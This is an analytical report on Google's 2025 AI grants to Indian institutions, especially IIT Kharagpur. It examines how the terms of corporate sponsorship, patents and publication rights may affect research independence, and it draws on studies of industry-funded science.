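Google also announced smaller sums in December 2025, including $400,000 for health models and $50,000 for IIT Bombay to build a database of diseases and genetic conditions. With two start-up grants of $50,000 each, that month's funding comes to about $15 million. Outlook Business' *Google Steps up India Commitment With $13 Mn for AI Innovation* gives a lower total, perhaps because it leaves out the $2 million for the farmers' language model.

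Kharagpur's $5 million is the largest grant to one institution in the table. The four government centres received an average of $2 million each (Google did not publish the individual shares), but each centre works mainly on one subject. If Kharagpur split its money equally six ways, among four research fields, education and campus tools, each would get about $830,000. A language team at Kharagpur would then have less than half of what Google gave the hub at IIT Bombay.

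The IIT Bombay grant is a reasonable comparison for that language team because both involve university research on the same subject. But Google called the grant a "founding contribution", so the hub may also be looking for other donors. The government centres were already public projects before Google added its money. Wadhwani AI's grants pay largely for building and testing services, so they are a better guide to the cost of a farming app than of a research group.

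Kharagpur's work might overlap with some of these projects, including the government farming centre at IIT Ropar. The institute could share data with them instead of paying to collect it again. Materials science is the only one of Kharagpur's four fields that no other grant in the table covers. An equal share of the Kharagpur grant would give that field about 7.7 crore rupees. That would pay for ten doctoral students and three research associates on the mixed budget's terms and leave roughly 2 crore for chips and laboratory equipment after a 20% overhead.

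## Does company money change what universities study?

Google's influence over the research at Kharagpur will depend partly on whether the $5 million is a gift or payment for agreed work.

### Gifts and sponsored research

With an unrestricted gift, the university decides how to spend the money, and the donor gets no rights to the results. A computer science professor could use such a gift to pay a student to study Santali grammar, then switch the work to speech recognition a year later without asking the donor.

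Sponsored research starts with a contract that usually sets out the tasks, timetable and budget, who will own the results, and whether the sponsor can read papers before publication. A company might pay for a professor to develop a program that recognises spoken Bengali, with 500 hours of recordings due in the first year. If the professor then decides that Santali needs the work more, she has to persuade the company to change the contract.

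A donor can also restrict a gift to a subject without asking for particular results. Google named four research fields for its grant, so the grant could be a gift of this kind. It could also be a contract, or a gift for the courses and a contract for the research. The reports in Free Press Journal, The Pioneer and Rediff don't show which it is, because none of them describes a contract or a deed of gift.

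Contracts can give a company a lot of control over research results. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed agreements between companies and American universities. In one, with a New York medical school, the company owned the results, treated all information about them as confidential, and let the school use them only for its own research and teaching. Harvard's standard contract lets the university keep its patents but gives the company an option to negotiate a licence, which can be exclusive. In the University of Maryland's template, the university promises to tell the sponsor about results, which include data and software as well as inventions, within 60 days. University contract staff told the researchers that companies usually ask for more than the templates offer.

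The definition of "results" matters in AI because a language project's most valuable product may be a dataset. If a sponsor controlled the data, a team could publish a paper about teaching advice in Bengali but not release the advice itself, and nobody else could train a model on it.

Federal grants in the United States usually leave researchers free to publish their results and build businesses on them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, developed the PageRank search algorithm as doctoral students at Stanford, on a project that three federal agencies funded. The government claimed no rights to the algorithm, which helped Page and Brin start a company with it.

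### Kharagpur's rules

IIT Kharagpur's office for sponsored research and consulting handles a project's accounts, recruitment and patents, and deals with the funder. The institute lists 1,125 research projects and 353 consultancy projects under way, and its sponsors include multinational companies.

When a funder approves a project at IIT Kharagpur, the lead researcher sends the SRIC office a form with the funder's approval letter. The *SRIC Project Acceptance form* records the sponsor, total amount, start date, duration and yearly budget. If the institute treats Google's money as sponsored research, it will soon have many of the missing details on file.

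Project staff also sign IIT Kharagpur's *Confidentiality Agreement*, in which they promise not to share any information about the project with anyone the lead researcher has not authorised. They agree that the papers, software and records they hold belong to the institute. A research associate who found that a chatbot gave dangerous farming advice in Bengali would need permission from the lead researcher, not the sponsor, to release the finding. But this agreement is between the institute and its staff, and the institute may make other promises to a company in a separate contract.

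The same agreement commits staff to the institute's intellectual property policy. IIT Kharagpur filed 279 patent applications and received 143 patents between 2018–19 and 2023–24, according to its yearly figures. Some of those patents came from older applications. In 2020–21, for example, the institute filed 20 applications and received 25 patents. The sponsored research office's description of 143 patents "out of 279" is therefore not a success rate. With fewer than 50 applications a year and more than 1,000 projects, most projects probably never lead to a patent, so the rules on papers and data will affect more researchers.

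Rules at other Indian institutes show what terms a company might expect. IISc, the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, keeps ownership of inventions from sponsored research unless the sponsor contributed ideas as well as money. A private funder can still get the first chance to license an invention, or an exclusive licence, for an agreed period. IIT Kanpur's *Detailed Guideline Notes for Sponsored Research Projects* leaves the terms to negotiation, with a preference for shared ownership. An exclusive licence can matter as much as ownership. If Google held one for a new crop-mapping method, an Indian start-up could not use the method even though Kharagpur owned it.

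### What a company can offer

Companies have resources that a public university often lacks. Google's include computing power, satellite maps of Indian farms and engineers who can run a service for millions of people. A university team can build a good tutoring program and still have no way to get it to many pupils. Google could add the same features to a product that pupils already use.

Collaborations between companies and universities also seem to produce influential research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which they produced the AI papers with the most impact. But companies can choose strong partners, so those researchers might have done well anyway.

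A team that relies on a company's technology may also be unable to repeat its own experiments later. If it builds a tutor on Gemini, for example, Google could change the model or end free access. The team can avoid this by using a model it can download and keep, such as Google's Gemma.

Company money helps most when it adds to public funding. In 2004 the US government cut university computer science spending by DARPA, its defence research agency, from $214 million to $123 million, and gave higher corporate funding as one reason. There is no sign of similar cuts at Kharagpur, where government grants have been rising.

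### Does research drift towards the sponsor's interests?

Some universities offer companies influence over research topics. Babina and colleagues quote a Virginia Tech research programme that tells companies they can "direct the focus" of its research by joining.

To measure what happens when public money is cut, Babina and colleagues studied grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They looked for narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. They compared researchers who depended on those fields with researchers whose fields had no such cut, both before and after the funding fell. The table gives the results per 1,000 researchers per year.

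| Outcome | Average | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at brand-new high-tech companies | 2.25 | −1.8 |
| Patents | 2.8 | +3.9 |
| Publications | 302 | −47 |

The type of research changed too. Publications in basic science fell by 26% of their average, while publications that later patents cited rose by 29%. The extra patents tended to be less influential than other patents.

Companies replaced some of the lost money. In fields where company funding was already common, researchers' private funding rose by 29%. Of the university researchers' patents that went to companies, more than 40% went to the company funding the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

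This is good evidence that losing public money changes research, but weaker evidence about company money, because the cuts left researchers with less money overall as well as a larger share from companies. Total funding fell by 14% and publications by about 15%, so smaller budgets alone could explain the drop in publications. They don't as easily explain the increase in patents.

The finding on start-ups is open to some doubt. Babina and colleagues also examined 27 sudden increases in federal funding. Researchers then published more and patented less, as expected, but the paper's text also reports fewer start-ups, as it does after funding cuts. That may be a misprint, since the next sentence describes all the effects as the opposite of those after a cut.

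Several differences make the numbers a poor forecast for Kharagpur. Google's grant adds to public funding instead of replacing it, so a professor with a government project can keep that project. The publication counts come from PubMed, a mainly medical database that leaves out most AI conferences. All 22 universities are American, and Indian public funders may attach conditions that American federal agencies don't. The incentive probably does carry over, since a company in either country has reason to seek some benefit from research it pays for. Professors' time is also limited in both countries, so hours spent on a crop project for Google can't be spent on mathematics.

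### What AI papers show

Gnewuch and Ruas studied AI research using 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders mainly from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Funding in the acknowledgements | Papers | Median citations | Citations to the ten most-cited fields | Average age of work cited |
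|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 77% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 75% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 72% | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers draw on a slightly narrower range of fields than publicly funded papers do, and on slightly newer work, though the difference in age is less than seven weeks. Differences this small do not suggest that company money has pulled AI research into very different fields. But the categories are broad, and research could easily shift within one. For example, a study of Hindi for a Google product and a study of Santali for village clinics would both count as language research.

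Gnewuch and Ruas also call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded papers about 2% more than average. Their own results weaken the point, since publicly funded and unfunded papers have an even stronger tendency to cite papers in their own group.

They report that 12% of company-funded papers are highly cited, compared with 4% of other funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. As a group adds papers of the same quality, its h-index grows more slowly than its number of papers, so this calculation makes large groups look worse. The median citations in the table are a fairer comparison, and the median for company-funded papers is still well above the other two.

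That lead does not prove that company money improves research. Companies may pick well-known teams that work on popular subjects. They also release free tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, and researchers who use a tool cite the paper that introduced it. The correlation between type of funding and citations is also only 0.133. Squared, that means funding type is associated with less than 2% of the variation in citations (Gnewuch and Ruas give 13.3%, apparently without squaring).

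A lottery among equally good applicants would separate the effect of the money from the choice of team. Researchers could then compare the winners' topics, papers and datasets with those of the other applicants. This would be difficult with the Kharagpur grant, because there seem to have been no rival applicants.

### Do critics hold back?

A researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid a study that could embarrass the sponsor, even if nobody asks her to. Financial ties are common. An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas summarise found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

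That figure doesn't show whether the ties changed what anyone wrote. A better test would compare what researchers with and without ties conclude about the same product, though it would still miss the studies that people decided not to start.

Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Google's own researchers reported that their crop model found barely a fifth of the monsoon maize. But admitting a technical weakness is easier than arguing that schools should stop using a sponsor's product. At Kharagpur, researchers might find it difficult to publish a comparison in which Sarvam's model beats Gemini in Bengali, or a trial in which pupils learn less with Gemini than without it.

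There is no evidence that Google or the institute has discouraged research critical of the company. Most of Kharagpur's research money comes from elsewhere, so most of its researchers could criticise Google without risking their own projects. A team whose students all depended on Google's grant would feel more pressure to avoid criticising it.

### Do researchers leave for the sponsor?

AI companies hire many academics. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. Babina and colleagues followed people who had worked on privately funded research and later joined one of about 500 companies that fund universities. One in five joined the company that had funded their work.

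That is far more than chance would predict if all 500 companies hired equally, though large companies hire more people and fund more research. Some students may also have chosen a project because they already wanted to work for its sponsor. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the paper by Babina and colleagues, found that researchers with a higher share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

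Losing people to industry is only partly a disadvantage for Kharagpur. Google wants the grant to train scientific and technical talent, so a graduate who takes a job at Google may be what both sides hoped for. Losing an experienced professor is more serious because doctoral students need supervisors. But Google's money could also fund a doctorate for someone who would otherwise have gone straight into a software job.

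### Terms that would protect independence

The most important protection is a right to publish results whatever they show. Google could still have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to ask the institute to remove the company's confidential information or apply for a patent first, but the company should not be able to stop a paper because the results are bad for Gemini.

The agreement could require the institute to release datasets under a licence that lets anyone use them, including Google's competitors. Personal details would need protection, and speakers would have to consent. Google and the institute planned free datasets under the Amplify Initiative, a separate project, but that promise may not extend to the new grant.

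Researchers should also be free to choose their models. A team working on Bengali might find that Sarvam's model is cheaper and good enough, and the team should be able to spend the money on it. Cash makes this easy, while Google Cloud credits would favour the models available on that platform.

Readers need to know who funded a paper, but Gnewuch and Ruas warn that authors sometimes leave funders out of their acknowledgements, and that support can include computing, data or access to models as well as money. Kharagpur's researchers could declare all such support in every paper, including any free use of Gemini.

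None of these four protections is publicly known to be in place for this grant. Kharagpur's confidentiality agreement lets the lead researcher authorise the release of data, but a contract with Google could restrict that. The institute could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing its agreement with Google, along with the sponsor, duration and yearly budget that its form already requires for each sponsored project.
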